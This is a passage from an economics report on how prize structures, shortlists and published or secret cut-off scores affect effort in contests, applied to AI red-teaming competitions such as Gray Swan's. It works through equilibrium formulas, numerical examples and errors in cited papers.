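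Could convex costs justify several prizes for an organiser who cares only about the best entry? Yoon shows that they can in principle, and gives a condition for it. However, the condition is demanding. If abilities are spread evenly and costs rise with any fixed power of performance, however high, it never holds, and a single prize still produces the best top entry. (This follows from working through Yoon's formulas for that family of costs.)

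### Equally matched entrants

Some theorists reach almost the opposite conclusion, recommending equal prizes for everyone except the person who comes last. Their models assume complete information, meaning that entrants know each other's abilities. In the simplest version, all entrants are equally able.

If equally matched entrants all performed predictably, any one of them could win by doing slightly better than the others, so each chooses a performance at random from a range. Competition drives their expected gains to zero, so together they spend as much on effort as the prizes are worth, however the organiser divides the money.

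With linear costs, the same spending produces the same total however the prize money is divided. With convex costs, the division matters because unequal prizes make performances more varied. An entrant who alternates between submitting very little and a great deal has a higher average cost than one who always submits the average of the two. Equal prizes keep performances closer together, so the same spending produces a larger total. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023) attribute the general result to Fang, Noe and Strack, who showed in 2020 that more unequal prizes lower expected effort when costs are convex and raise it when they are concave.

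Dividing the prize money can raise the expected total while lowering the expected best entry. With ten entrants who all have an ability of 1 and squared costs, splitting the budget into nine equal prizes raises the expected total from 1.82 to 3.13 compared with a single prize. But the expected best entry falls from 0.69 to 0.33, because no entrant will spend more than the ninth of the budget they could win.

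With linear or concave costs, the argument for equal prizes also depends on entrants knowing their rivals' abilities. Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, studied entrants who each have one of a limited number of ability levels and know only their own. They found that, under these costs, any uncertainty about rivals' abilities makes a single prize the only split that maximises expected effort. An earlier survey had conjectured that several prizes might be best in such cases. In an open red-teaming contest, where entrants come from many backgrounds and often don't know each other, uncertainty about ability is a much safer assumption than complete information.

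#### When entrants choose how much risk to take

In all the models so far, effort determines the quality of an entry exactly. Kim and colleagues also let each entrant choose how risky her work is. She chooses an average level of output, which takes effort, and can then add any gamble that leaves the average unchanged and never pushes output below zero. They have in mind researchers who choose which directions to pursue and when to stop experimenting. A red-teamer has a similar choice if she can either adapt an attack that usually works or try an idea that will probably fail but might defeat every model.

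Under these rules, a single prize maximises expected effort whatever the shape of the cost function. With concave costs, entrants have no reason to add risk, so the earlier result applies. With convex costs, entrants do better to work at a steady level and gamble on the outcome than to vary their effort. Every entrant then chooses the same effort however the prizes are split, so equal prizes no longer have an advantage.

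The split still affects the gambles. With convex costs, more unequal prizes lead entrants to take more risk, which spreads out the results and improves the best one. The table shows the size of the effect for the ten equally able entrants with squared costs. (The numbers are calculations from the formulas in the paper.)

| Ten equally able entrants | Total, one prize | Total, nine equal prizes | Best entry, one prize | Best entry, nine equal prizes |
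|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort alone fixes quality | 1.82 | 3.13 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Entrants also choose their risk | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.18 | 0.25 |

For an organiser looking for one exceptional attack, this may be the best argument for a large first prize. The prize gives people a reason to try long shots, and the organiser loses very little when those fail. However, the model makes gambling unusually easy, since entrants can choose any fair gamble at no extra cost. *Distributional Competition* (2026) instead lets entrants choose any spread of results, with costs that depend on the spread.

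Luck that entrants do not choose can instead favour spreading out the prize money. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) considers an organiser who does not know how noisy the results will be and wants to maximise effort in the worst case. The best prize structure for this organiser spreads incentives over all the ranks instead of concentrating them at one or two. The steps between prizes are still larger near the top, because increasing a step there gives extra money to fewer people.

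### Entrants who dislike risk or losing

Most of these models assume that entrants care only about their average winnings. Someone who relies on prize money to pay the rent may prefer a good chance of $500 to a small chance of $10,000, even if the latter is worth more on average. Moldovanu and Sela conjectured but did not prove that several prizes would be best when entrants are sufficiently risk-averse.

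Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Optimal contest design*, proved a result of this kind for equally able entrants with convex costs. In their model, the organiser chooses the prizes and how closely they depend on performance, and wants the highest total effort net of the prize money. If entrants are risk-averse or indifferent to risk, the organiser does best by giving equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed entrant. The organiser should also make the competition less intense, either by capping the performance that counts or by leaving some of the outcome to chance. If entrants enjoy risk, a single prize is best again.

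A cap on the performance that counts can raise the total because it stops entrants from wasting effort on outdoing each other at the top. But an exceptional attack would come from that competition, so a cap would be a strange choice for someone seeking the strongest attack.

People may also feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, model entrants who compare what they win with what they might have won. If an entrant has a probability P of winning a prize, its value to her is

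P − θP(1 − P)

times the prize, where θ measures the strength of her loss aversion. With θ = 1.5 and a one-in-ten chance of winning, the sum comes to −0.035. She would rather not compete for the prize at all, even if competing took no effort.

In Ryvkin and Wu's model, the organiser knows only that costs are convex and not too high overall. The split that guarantees the most effort again pays everyone equally except last place. If θ is at most 1, last place should receive nothing. If θ is higher, last place should receive something, because a guaranteed payment makes entering more attractive, although some people will still stay out. This second case is an exception to the rule that a prize for last place only weakens incentives.

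These models may describe some red-teamers well, particularly those who do the work for a living. An organiser can use them to work out how to get more total effort from such people. None of the results for risk-averse or loss-averse entrants shows that sharing the money would improve the best entry.

### Twenty equal prizes and proportional shares

In one of its contests, Gray Swan paid $500 to each of the top 20 entrants. Suppose 100 people with evenly spread abilities compete under a rule like this, with a total budget of 1. Each prize is then worth 0.05, and nobody will spend more than that to win one. With linear costs, the expected best entry is 0.04, compared with 0.495 for a single prize. The expected total falls much less, from 0.98 to 0.79. (These figures also come from Yoon's formulas.)

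The twenty prizes do motivate more people. With one prize, an entrant of ability 0.9 submits almost nothing, because she has almost no chance of beating all 99 rivals. With twenty prizes, her performance is about 0.04, nearly as high as the strongest entrant's. If the effort required rises with the square of performance instead, the twenty prizes more than double the total, but the best entry is still about 70% lower than with one prize.

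Twenty equal prizes therefore suit an organiser who wants serious work from a few dozen capable people, perhaps to build a varied test set or to find recruits. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* also finds that equal prizes for a certain number of top finishers suit an organiser who wants to maximise participation. Twenty equal prizes are a poor choice for finding the strongest attack, because an entrant who is sure of finishing in the top twenty has no financial reason to improve.

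For entrants who care only about their average winnings, splitting the pool in proportion to successful attacks is equivalent to a raffle in which each successful attack is a ticket for the whole pool. Economists call this raffle a Tullock contest, and it is one of the formats that Letina and colleagues study. Zhang notes more generally that dividing a budget can be equivalent to awarding one prize with some randomness.

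The raffle weakens the incentive to be far ahead, because a small lead brings only a slightly larger share. Take ten entrants with an ability of 1 and linear costs. Under proportional shares each submits 0.09, which makes a total of 0.9. If the whole pool went to the top performer, the expected total would be 1 and the expected best entry 0.53. With squared costs, proportional shares produce the higher total, 2.12 compared with 1.82, but the best entry is again far lower, at 0.21 compared with 0.69. (These are calculations from the standard equilibrium conditions for each format.)

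Proportional shares therefore help increase the total, which in Gray Swan's contests meant the number of successful attacks. An organiser could give more credit for attacks on models that are harder to break, but the reward would still rise gradually with performance, without a jump for first place.

An organiser who wants both a strong best entry and broad effort can split the budget between two prize rules. With linear costs, performance depends additively on the gaps between prizes, so the results of a mixture are easy to predict. In the contest with 100 entrants, putting half the money on first place and dividing the other half equally among the top twenty gives an expected best entry of about 0.27 and an expected total of about 0.89. The best entry is more than six times as high as with the twenty equal prizes alone, and the total is also higher.

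## How a shortlist with a published cut-off score changes effort

In the standard model, an organiser can improve the best entry by admitting only the two most able registrants and publishing the third-ranked registrant's ability score. When many people register, the best entry is about a third better than in an open contest, and total performance is the same. *Incentive Effects of a Cut-off Score* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves both results for entrants with linear costs.

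### The order of events

Before looking at anyone's score, the organiser decides how many of the n registrants to admit (m) and how to divide the prize money. The organiser then admits the m most able and publishes the score of the registrant in place m + 1. The admitted entrants, or finalists, choose their performances only after seeing this score.

Liu and colleagues see fairness as the reason to publish the score, since people who miss out can then tell why. But the score also changes what the finalists believe about each other, and so how hard they work. This is a reason to fix the size of the shortlist in advance. If the organiser chose it after seeing the scores, the choice would give the finalists clues about their rivals.

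### What finalists learn from the score

Write y for the cut-off score and F(t) for the probability that a randomly chosen registrant has an ability below t. Once a finalist has seen the score, she knows that every other finalist is above y. The probability that a given rival's ability is below t becomes

P(t) = (F(t) − F(y)) / (1 − F(y)).

This is the original distribution with everything below y removed and the rest scaled up so that the probabilities add to 1 again. Statisticians call it a truncated distribution.

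Suppose ten people register, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the organiser admits two. The cut-off score is 0.7. A finalist of ability 0.9 had a 90% chance of being stronger than any particular registrant, but her chance of being stronger than the other finalist is (0.9 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or 67%. The other finalist is stronger than a typical registrant, but is now her only rival. In an open contest she would have to be stronger than all nine others, and her chance of that is 0.9⁹, or 39%.

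Publishing the score also simplifies the finalists' beliefs about one another. Once they know y, the excluded registrants provide no further information, and each finalist's ability is an independent draw from the truncated distribution. Two finalists with different abilities therefore hold the same beliefs about a third. Without a published score, a finalist would have to guess the cut-off partly from her own ability. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* that the usual kind of equilibrium then exists only under an extra condition.

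### How hard the finalists work

From this point the finalists are in an ordinary contest with m entrants, except that their abilities come from the truncated distribution. The equilibrium follows by the same steps as in the open contest. With one prize worth 1, a finalist who copies the submission of someone with ability z now wins with probability P(z)ᵐ⁻¹. Writing b for the rule that all the finalists follow and p for the density of the truncated distribution, this gives

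b′(x) = (m − 1) x P(x)ᵐ⁻² p(x).

A finalist whose ability is barely above the cut-off y is almost certain to lose, so she submits almost nothing, and b starts from zero at y. Integrating b′ from y to x gives the performance of a finalist with ability x. Liu and colleagues also check that no larger deviation pays. A finalist's payoff rises as the ability she imitates increases towards her own, and falls once it exceeds her own.

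With two finalists and evenly spread abilities, P(x)ᵐ⁻² equals 1 and p(x) equals 1/(1 − y), so the rule is

b(x; y) = (x² − y²) / (2(1 − y)).

A finalist of ability 0.9 who sees a cut-off of 0.7 submits 0.53, compared with 0.31 in the open contest with ten entrants. She works about 70% harder on the shortlist because a little extra effort is far more likely to decide the result, even though her chance of winning is already much better.

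A higher cut-off can make a given finalist work harder or less hard. With a cut-off of 0.3, the same woman would submit an entry with a performance of 0.51. Her performance peaks at 0.56, when the cut-off is also about 0.56. It falls to 0.43 with a cut-off of 0.8 and to 0.29 with a cut-off of 0.85, because her rival is then probably stronger than she is. But the strongest finalist is usually well above the cut-off, and the best entry improves on average as the cut-off rises.

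### Ten registrants and two finalists

For a given cut-off y, the formula above gives an expected best entry of

1/4 + 5y/12.

The cut-off is the third-highest of ten abilities, which averages 8/11, or about 0.73. The expected best entry is therefore about 0.55, which is 23% higher than the 0.45 expected in the open contest.

The expected total is 9/11, or 0.82, in both contests. The table shows where it comes from. (The figures for individual places come from putting numbers into the equilibrium formulas.)

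| Registrant | Open contest | Two finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Most able | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Second most able | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Other eight together | 0.16 | 0 |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The shortlist removes eight people who would have done about a fifth of the work. The two finalists together do exactly that much extra work, and the stronger one does about two thirds of it. The shortlist therefore shifts effort towards the person who will produce the best entry, but it doesn't make entrants more productive.

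With one prize and linear costs, the expected total effort equals the expected ability of the second most able contestant. A shortlist of two or more always includes that person, so it doesn't change the total. With two equal prizes, the expected total equals the expected ability of the third most able contestant, so a shortlist of three or more doesn't change it.

This is close to a result in auction theory that different auction formats raise the same revenue if they always give the item to the same bidder and leave the weakest bidder with nothing. Moldovanu and Sela used that theory in *Contest Architecture* (2004) to study total effort in contests with several rounds. They point out that no similar result holds for the highest effort or for non-linear costs, so a shortlist can change the best entry without changing total effort.

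### Larger contests and longer shortlists

When a great many people register, the cut-off score approaches the highest possible ability, and so do the abilities of all the finalists. Their performances still differ, because each finalist's effort depends on where she stands within the narrow range that remains. With one prize, a finalist who is stronger than a share P of that range submits about Pᵐ⁻¹ times the highest possible ability. Averaging this over the position of the strongest of m finalists gives an expected best entry of

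m/(2m − 1) × the highest possible ability.

With two finalists the fraction is 2/3. It falls towards 1/2, the limit for an open contest, as the shortlist gets longer. The relative gain over an open contest from a shortlist of m is therefore 1/(2m − 1), which shrinks quickly as m grows. The last two columns of the table use the paper's exact formula for evenly spread abilities.

| Finalists | Best entry, as a share of the highest possible ability (very many registrants) | Gain over open entry (very many registrants) | Gain with 100 registrants | Gain with 10 registrants |
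|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 32% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 5% | 5% | none |

When there are many registrants, the most able entrant in an open contest supplies half of the total effort, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If only two of them become finalists, the stronger supplies two thirds and the other one third. The finalists take on the quarter of the total that everyone else would have supplied, and they split it two to one, the same ratio as their efforts in the open contest.

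On these numbers, most practical shortlists for red-teaming would probably do little to improve the best entry in this way. In the indirect prompt injection contest, 50 of the 464 participants did most of the work. If an organiser had admitted the 50 most able of the 464 and published the fifty-first score, the model with evenly spread abilities would predict a best entry only about 1% better than in an open contest. A long shortlist may still be sensible for other reasons, such as security or the cost of judging entries, but it probably wouldn't make the strongest attacker work much harder.

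A larger prize could match even the full gain from a two-person shortlist. With linear costs, every performance grows in proportion to the prize. An organiser with ten registrants could match the shortlist's best entry by keeping the contest open and raising the prize by 23%, for example from $100,000 to $123,000. This would also raise total performance by 23%, which the shortlist would not. With very many registrants, the prize would have to rise by a third. A shortlist is attractive when the budget is fixed and the organiser already has good information about ability. If finding the two best people takes expensive tests or interviews, a larger prize may be a better use of the money.

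#### Other routes to a final between two people

Economists had found advantages in a two-person final before this model. The earlier paper *Contest Architecture* considers an organiser who cannot observe ability and splits the field into divisions, whose winners meet in a final. With linear costs and enough entrants, splitting the field into two divisions produces the highest individual effort. Splitting does not raise total effort above that of a single open contest.

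A final between division winners can leave out one of the two most able entrants. If ten entrants are split at random into two divisions of five, the top two have a 4/9 chance of being in the same division, and only one of them can go through. Entrants also spend effort on the first round. A shortlist based on existing scores avoids both problems, as long as the scores are accurate.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), an earlier paper by the team behind the published-score model, also favours shortlisting two finalists to get the best entry when the cut-off is kept secret.

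### Prizes for a short shortlist

Liu and colleagues proved that, for any shortlist size, a single prize maximises both the best entry and the total. Their proof extends the argument for open contests. Each gap between adjacent prizes has a separate effect, so the organiser does best to put the whole budget into the gap that produces the most. This means giving equal prizes to the top few finalists and nothing to the rest. Comparing different numbers of winners then shows that one winner is best for every distribution of abilities.

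A second prize lowers the best entry more with a short shortlist than in a large open contest. With only two finalists, even the one who comes last wins the second prize. If the organiser splits the money three to one, as Galton proposed, each finalist is certain of a quarter of it and competes only for the remaining half. Each finalist's performance falls by 50%, and the expected best entry in the ten-person example drops from 0.55 to 0.28. In an open contest with ten entrants, the same split lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.38. With a second prize this large, a two-person shortlist therefore produces a worse best entry than an open contest.

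Appearance fees have a similar effect if they come out of the prize budget. Suppose an organiser with $25,000 guarantees each of two finalists $5,000 for taking part. Only $15,000 remains to compete for, so performances are 40% lower than with a single $25,000 prize. The model leaves out a good reason to pay such fees. A skilled attacker may otherwise refuse to spend weeks on a contest she has a one-in-two chance of losing.

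### Numerical tests

The proof that two finalists are best holds in the limit, as the number of registrants grows. For evenly spread abilities, Liu and colleagues proved that two are best however many people register. They also computed the best entry for two other distributions, one in which high abilities are common and an exponential one in which they are rare but have no upper limit. Two finalists were best at every contest size they tested for all three distributions.

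The paper describes the gain as approaching one third with eight or fewer registrants, which seems too high. With eight registrants, its own formulas give a gain of 21% for evenly spread abilities and 15% for the exponential distribution. The gain reaches 30% with 34 registrants if abilities are evenly spread, but is still only 26% with 100 registrants under the exponential distribution.

The shape of the distribution matters even more when a few people are far better than everyone else. Although the paper states its result for any distribution, the proof assumes a limit on how fast ability rises from one rank to the next, which rules out distributions with no highest ability. One such distribution is a Pareto distribution in which doubling the ability threshold always leaves a quarter as many people at or above it. Two finalists still beat three there, but the gain over an open contest,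 calculated by applying the paper's equilibrium to this distribution, is only about 20% in the limit. The most able registrant is often so far ahead of the second that even a two-person final puts little pressure on her.

#### Noisy scores

Organisers rarely know ability exactly, so the paper also tests a shortlist based on noisy scores. Each registrant's score is

0.6 × true ability + 0.4 × noise,

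where the noise is an independent draw from the same distribution as ability. The organiser admits the two people with the highest scores, and will sometimes leave out the best registrant by mistake. Liu and colleagues report that the two-person contest still produced a better best entry than the open contest for all three distributions, and that it came close to the result with perfect scores.

This is encouraging for an organiser with decent data, but the test is milder than a noise weight of 0.4 suggests. The correlation between score and true ability is still about 0.83. An organiser might achieve that correlation with a contestant's results from many similar contests, but probably not with an application form that asks for an affiliation and a paragraph about experience.

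The test also leaves open how finalists should respond to noisy scores. In the theory, a finalist who sees a cut-off of 0.7 knows that her rival's ability is above 0.7. If the scores are noisy, either finalist may have made the shortlist by luck. The paper leaves a full theory of this case to future work.

### When a low cut-off score weakens effort

In an appendix to the paper, Liu and colleagues report an example in which three or four finalists produce a stronger best entry than two when the number of registrants is moderate. Each registrant in the example has a 99% chance of being ordinary, with an ability spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and a 1% chance of being exceptional, with an ability that averages 0.98.

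They attribute this to cases where the third-ranked registrant is also exceptional. Her published score reveals that both finalists are strong, and this certainty, they argue, lets the stronger finalist ease off. But the equilibrium formula implies that when the cut-off is high, the finalists are closely matched and the stronger one submits an attack at about two thirds of her ability on average, more than she would with a longer shortlist.

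A low cut-off is more likely to reduce a strong entrant's effort. In a starker version with 50 registrants, exceptional people have abilities close to 1 and everyone else is close to 0. In an open contest, an exceptional entrant knows that there is a 39% chance that at least one of her 49 rivals is also exceptional. If she is instead on a shortlist of two and the published score is close to 0, she knows that the 48 excluded people are all ordinary and that only one rival could threaten her. When she is the only exceptional registrant, she will on average put the chance of a serious rival at about 27%, so she works less hard than in the open contest.

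In this version, the expected best entry is 0.077 in the open contest and 0.073 with two finalists. Both numbers are low because most contests of this size attract nobody exceptional. At the paper's exact parameters, where ordinary entrants have a little more ability, its formulas appear to give a slightly higher expected best entry with two finalists than with three, whether there are 50 or 100 registrants. The example may therefore need more extreme numbers than the paper gives, but its general point still holds.

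In a red-teaming contest, publishing the cut-off score can lower the strongest applicant's effort as well as raise it. If one applicant is outstanding and the rest are weak, she would learn from a low published cut-off that she can probably win without finding her best attack. Publication makes much more sense when there are two strong applicants and a close third.

### What depends on linear costs

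The results on finalists' beliefs and the existence of a single equilibrium hold for any cost that rises smoothly with performance. The proofs about prizes and shortlist size require linear costs because they add up the effects of separate prize gaps.

If costs rise with the square of performance, the total does depend on the size of the shortlist. The table shows the limit for very many registrants when the prize and the highest possible ability both equal 1. (These figures come from the paper's general equilibrium formula, which allows for such costs.)

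| Finalists | Best entry, linear costs | Total, linear costs | Best entry, squared costs | Total, squared costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.82 |
| Open contest | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

With squared costs, two finalists still produce a higher best entry than any other shortlist in the table, but the gain over an open contest falls from 33% to 20%, and the total falls by a third. The two finalists can no longer make up for the people left out, because pushing two people very hard is harder than getting moderate performances from many.

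An organiser who cares only about the strongest attack might accept this loss. One who also wants material for a test set must weigh the two goals, a trade-off that does not appear in models with linear effort costs. Data from real contests do not establish whether effort costs in red-teaming are linear.

### What depends on skill without luck

The argument for a shortlist also depends on the most able finalist always producing the best entry. In the ten-person example, the eight excluded people would have contributed 19% of the total but never the winning entry, so an organiser who wants the best single attack loses nothing by excluding them.

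When people find attacks by trial and error, luck plays a part, so one of the eight excluded people would occasionally have found the strongest attack. The organiser must then weigh the extra effort from the two finalists against those eight lost chances. The formulas in this model set the value of those chances to zero, so the 33% gain is best read as the benefit of stronger competition alone, with nothing subtracted for the attacks the excluded people would have found.

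## What changes when the cut-off score is kept secret

An organiser who keeps the cut-off score secret tells finalists only that they have qualified. Existing red-teaming programmes with restricted entry are closer to this case than to one with a published cut-off, since none is known to announce its cut-off. Contest theory offers less guidance here, because two research teams that studied secret cut-offs gave opposite advice on how many people to admit, and each made a mistake in working out how finalists would behave.

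### Opposite answers to the same question

In both models, each finalist knows her own ability, how abilities are spread among registrants, how many people registered and how many places there were.

In an earlier version of *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests*, Sun and colleagues concluded that an organiser with room for everyone should admit everyone. They found that every finalist submits less than she would in an open contest, regardless of her ability, the prizes, the costs or the spread of abilities. They called this counter-intuitive, given Moldovanu and Sela's result that a final between two division winners can beat an open contest. In their simulations with 20 registrants, organisers short of space did best with either two finalists or as many as would fit.

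*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025), by the team that later studied published scores, recommends two finalists and a single prize when the goal is the best possible entry. It claims that the gain over an open contest grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of registrants. To maximize total performance, it recommends a longer shortlist with equal prizes for everyone except the last finalist. In large contests, the best length is about 15% of registrants if abilities are evenly spread, and never more than about 32%. The paper claims that the gain in total performance grows faster, in proportion to the number of registrants.

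### What a finalist should believe about her rival

The two papers disagree because they give finalists different beliefs. A small example shows which beliefs are right.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla register for a contest with two places. Ana, whose ability is a, learns that she and Ben are in. How likely is it that Ben's ability is z? That depends partly on how common this ability is among registrants, which is the density f(z). It also depends on Carla, who missed out and so must be weaker than both of them. The probability of that is F(min(a, z)), where min(a, z) is the lower of the two finalists' abilities. By Bayes' rule, Ana should therefore give each possible ability z the weight

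f(z) × F(min(a, z)),

and then scale the weights so that they add up to 1.

The 2025 paper's formula gives this weight. Sun and colleagues' earlier formula agrees when Ben is weaker than Ana, but has 1 in place of F(a) when he is stronger. If Ben is weaker than Ana, she gets in whatever Carla's ability, but if he is stronger, she gets in only if Carla is weaker than she is. Ana's admission is therefore evidence against Ben being stronger. Sun and colleagues reasoned correctly that if Ana is in and Ben is stronger, he is certain to be in as well, but they did not account for this evidence.

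Suppose abilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and Ana's is 0.5. In an open contest, she has a 25% chance of being the strongest of the three. Once she knows she is in the top two, the correct weights raise this to 33%. The earlier weights from Sun and colleagues lower it to 20%. That cannot be right, because making the shortlist rules out only the case in which she is the weakest, so it must raise her chance of being the strongest.

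The same holds in contests of any size. Write J(x) for the probability that a registrant of ability x makes the shortlist. Once she is on it, her chance of being the ablest is

F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ / J(x).

Because J(x) is a probability, dividing by it can only raise her chance. The earlier version of Sun and colleagues' paper instead divides by a number that is always at least 1, so finalists in that model become more pessimistic when they are admitted, and submit less. The advice to admit everyone depends on this error.

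The effort formula in that version is also inconsistent with the beliefs the version assumes. With Ana at 0.5, those beliefs imply that a rival is twice as likely to be slightly stronger than she is as slightly weaker. She would gain by submitting a little more than the formula prescribes, because she would overtake those slightly stronger rivals with little extra effort.

### More effort than the prize is worth

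The 2025 paper has the right beliefs, but its effort formula fails a simple test. With evenly spread abilities, linear costs, two finalists and a single prize of 1, performance rises with ability at the rate

b′(x) = (n − 1)x / ((n − 1) − (n − 2)x).

Adding this up from 0 to 1 gives the performance of the ablest possible finalist. Her ability is 1, so her cost equals her performance, and she is certain to win. (The figures come from putting numbers into the paper's formula.)

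| Registrants | Performance of the ablest finalist | Her net gain from winning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 1.66 | −0.66 |
| 100 | 3.68 | −2.68 |

With five registrants, she would spend 1.13 to win a prize worth 1. She would do better to submit nothing, so the formula cannot describe an equilibrium. As the number of registrants grows, her loss and the supposed advantage of the shortlist both grow without limit.

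Gains of this size are impossible whenever abilities have an upper limit. Any finalist can avoid a loss by submitting nothing, so on average the finalists' combined costs cannot exceed the prize money. If the prizes add up to 1, costs are linear and nobody's ability is above 1, then expected total performance cannot exceed 1. An open contest with a single prize and 100 registrants whose abilities are evenly spread produces a total of 0.98, so any improvement is at most about 2%.

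The expected best entry also cannot be more than 1. In a large open contest it is about 0.5, so a shortlist with the same prize money could not do much more than double it, whether the cut-off is secret or published.

### Why the first-order condition is not enough

Both teams found their formulas in the usual way, by solving the first-order condition, which holds at any effort level where a tiny change brings no gain. Such a level may be the worst choice nearby instead of the best, and there may be a much better choice further away.

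The 2025 paper also checked that performance under its formula is never negative and always rises with ability, and concluded from this that the equilibrium exists. Those checks would be enough in an open contest, or one with a published cut-off, because everyone who considers a given performance sees the same chance of winning with it. They are not enough when the cut-off is secret, because finalists of different ability see different chances of winning with the same performance.

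Suppose a finalist of ability x submits what someone of lower ability z would submit. With a single prize and linear costs, her expected payoff is

F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ / J(x) − b(z)/x.

Her chance of winning depends on J(x), because her beliefs come from her own ability. But the formula for b(z) uses J(z), because it comes from the weaker person's beliefs. Working out how her payoff changes with z shows that she gains by moving up towards her own level only when

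x/J(x) > z/J(z).

If this fails for every ability below hers, she does best to submit nothing.

With four registrants and two finalists, the ablest finalist in the table would make a small profit under the formula, but every finalist of ability below 0.75 would rather submit nothing, because x/J(x) falls as ability rises from 0 to 0.75. A finalist of ability 0.5, for instance, would have to spend 0.32 for a 25% chance of winning a prize of 1.

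The problem is that the formula combines the beliefs of finalists who disagree. In a contest with ten registrants and two finalists, a finalist of ability 0.5 knows that eight people did worse than she did, so the field may well be weak, and a rival close to her own level is quite likely. A finalist of ability 0.9 thinks a rival around 0.5 is about forty times less likely than the first finalist does. The formula makes performance rise steeply around 0.5 because finalists at that level expect close competition there. It then requires the stronger finalist to perform that much better too, although she thinks she is very unlikely to face a rival at that level.

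Any one finalist's beliefs about her rival add up to a probability of 1. But if you take the density at 0.1 from a finalist of ability 0.1, the density at 0.2 from a finalist of ability 0.2, and so on across the range, the total is 2.47. This is why the spending given by the formula can exceed the whole prize.

### When a secret contest has an equilibrium

Sun and colleagues have since revised their paper and reversed its main conclusion. They now find that, with a single prize, each finalist submits less as the shortlist gets longer, so two finalists produce the best top entry. They add that an equilibrium in which all finalists follow the same rule and abler ones submit more exists only if a quantity they call "inflated ability" rises with true ability. By the argument above, that quantity is x/J(x) in this report's notation.

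Admission inflates a weak finalist's ability much more than a strong one's. The strong finalist's chance of getting in, J(x), was close to 1, so she learns little from admission. The weak finalist had almost no chance, so she can infer from getting in that the field is weak, and she should compete much harder than she would have in an open contest. If this effect is large enough, the weak finalist has a stronger incentive than the strong one, and the usual equilibrium no longer holds.

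The condition is very restrictive. (The following cases come from applying it to particular distributions.)

- If abilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1, it holds only when the organiser excludes at most one person.
- If even the weakest registrant has some minimum ability above zero, it never holds for a shortlist that excludes anyone.
- With ten registrants and two finalists, it can hold if nearly everyone is very weak. Among distributions in which F(x) is a power of x, at least half the registrants must have an ability below 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

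The last case may be plausible for an open call that attracts many novices and a few experts, but it doesn't describe a programme that invites only experienced people well, since they all have at least some ability.

Similar trouble can arise without a shortlist. In *Optimal Disclosure of Value Distribution Information in All-pay Auctions*, Lu and Wang (2019) study two players who each value the prize at either a high or a low amount. Neither knows which of two distributions these values come from, so a player's own value is a clue to her rival's. Lu and Wang find that when the ratio of the high value to the low one is above a threshold, a monotone equilibrium arises, in which players with higher values bid more.

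When the condition fails, contestants may randomise, or strong finalists may sometimes submit less than weak ones. The formulas above can't predict the result in that case, so an organiser with a secret cut-off has no reliable estimate of how a shortlist would change the strongest attack.

### What publishing the score solves

In their later work on published cut-offs, Liu and colleagues write that these earlier models "often lack guarantees of equilibrium existence". This criticism applies to their own 2025 paper as well as the one by Sun and colleagues. They no longer claim a gain that grows with the logarithm of the number of registrants, and instead claim the gain of one third described in the previous section.

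Publishing the score works because it gives all the finalists the same beliefs about their rivals. The probabilities in the effort formula then add up to 1, and no finalist has to spend more than the prize is worth.

These shared beliefs also let Liu and colleagues rule out equilibria in which all finalists follow the same rule but an abler one performs worse than a less able one. When the cut-off score is public, a given performance earns every finalist the same expected prize. Extra performance takes the abler finalist less effort, so if it is worthwhile for the less able one, it is worthwhile for her too. This argument fails when the cut-off is secret, because the two finalists may disagree about how much the extra performance improves their chances.

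### Published compared with secret

Keeping the cut-off score secret can produce a stronger best entry than publishing it, when the secret contest has the usual kind of equilibrium. The gain of one third comes from comparing a published shortlist with an open contest, so it does not show that publishing the score is better than keeping it secret.

The table compares the two policies in cases that meet Sun and colleagues' condition. Each shortlist has two finalists, and there is a single prize of 1. In the row with ten registrants, half of them have an ability below 0.004 and about one in ten is above 0.43. (The figures are calculations from the equilibrium formulas for each contest and do not appear in the papers.)

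| Registrants | Measure | Open contest | Published cut-off | Secret cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, evenly spread abilities | Best entry | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| | Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 10, mostly very weak | Best entry | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| | Total | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

In both cases, a shortlist with a secret cut-off score improves the best entry much more than one with a published score. One reason is that publishing the score can reduce the effort of finalists who barely passed it and of strong finalists who see that it is low. If the score is secret, neither group can be sure how far above it they are.

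For total performance, the advantage of secrecy is general. With a single prize and linear costs, a finalist of ability x facing a published cut-off submits, on average over the possible cut-offs, her open-contest performance divided by J(x). With a secret cut-off, the formula builds up her performance in small steps from the bottom, and divides the step at each ability t by J(t). Because weaker people are less likely to make the shortlist, J(t) is smaller than J(x), so she submits more. The total is therefore higher under secrecy whenever the condition for an equilibrium holds. (This follows from combining the two teams' formulas; neither team states it.)

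The comparison has limited practical use because the condition rarely holds. When abilities are evenly spread and more than one person is excluded, a secret score has no equilibrium of the usual kind to compare with the one under a published score. An organiser who publishes the score gets predictable behaviour and can explain the decision to the people left out. It is an open question whether she also gets a stronger attack than she would by keeping the score secret.

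The organizer would also need to keep the cut-off from leaking. If registrants already have public ratings, finalists may be able to estimate the cut-off by looking up the ratings of people who were not invited. Gray Swan's public leaderboards could make this possible if the company used them to choose people for a private contest.

### Revealing more than the cut-off score

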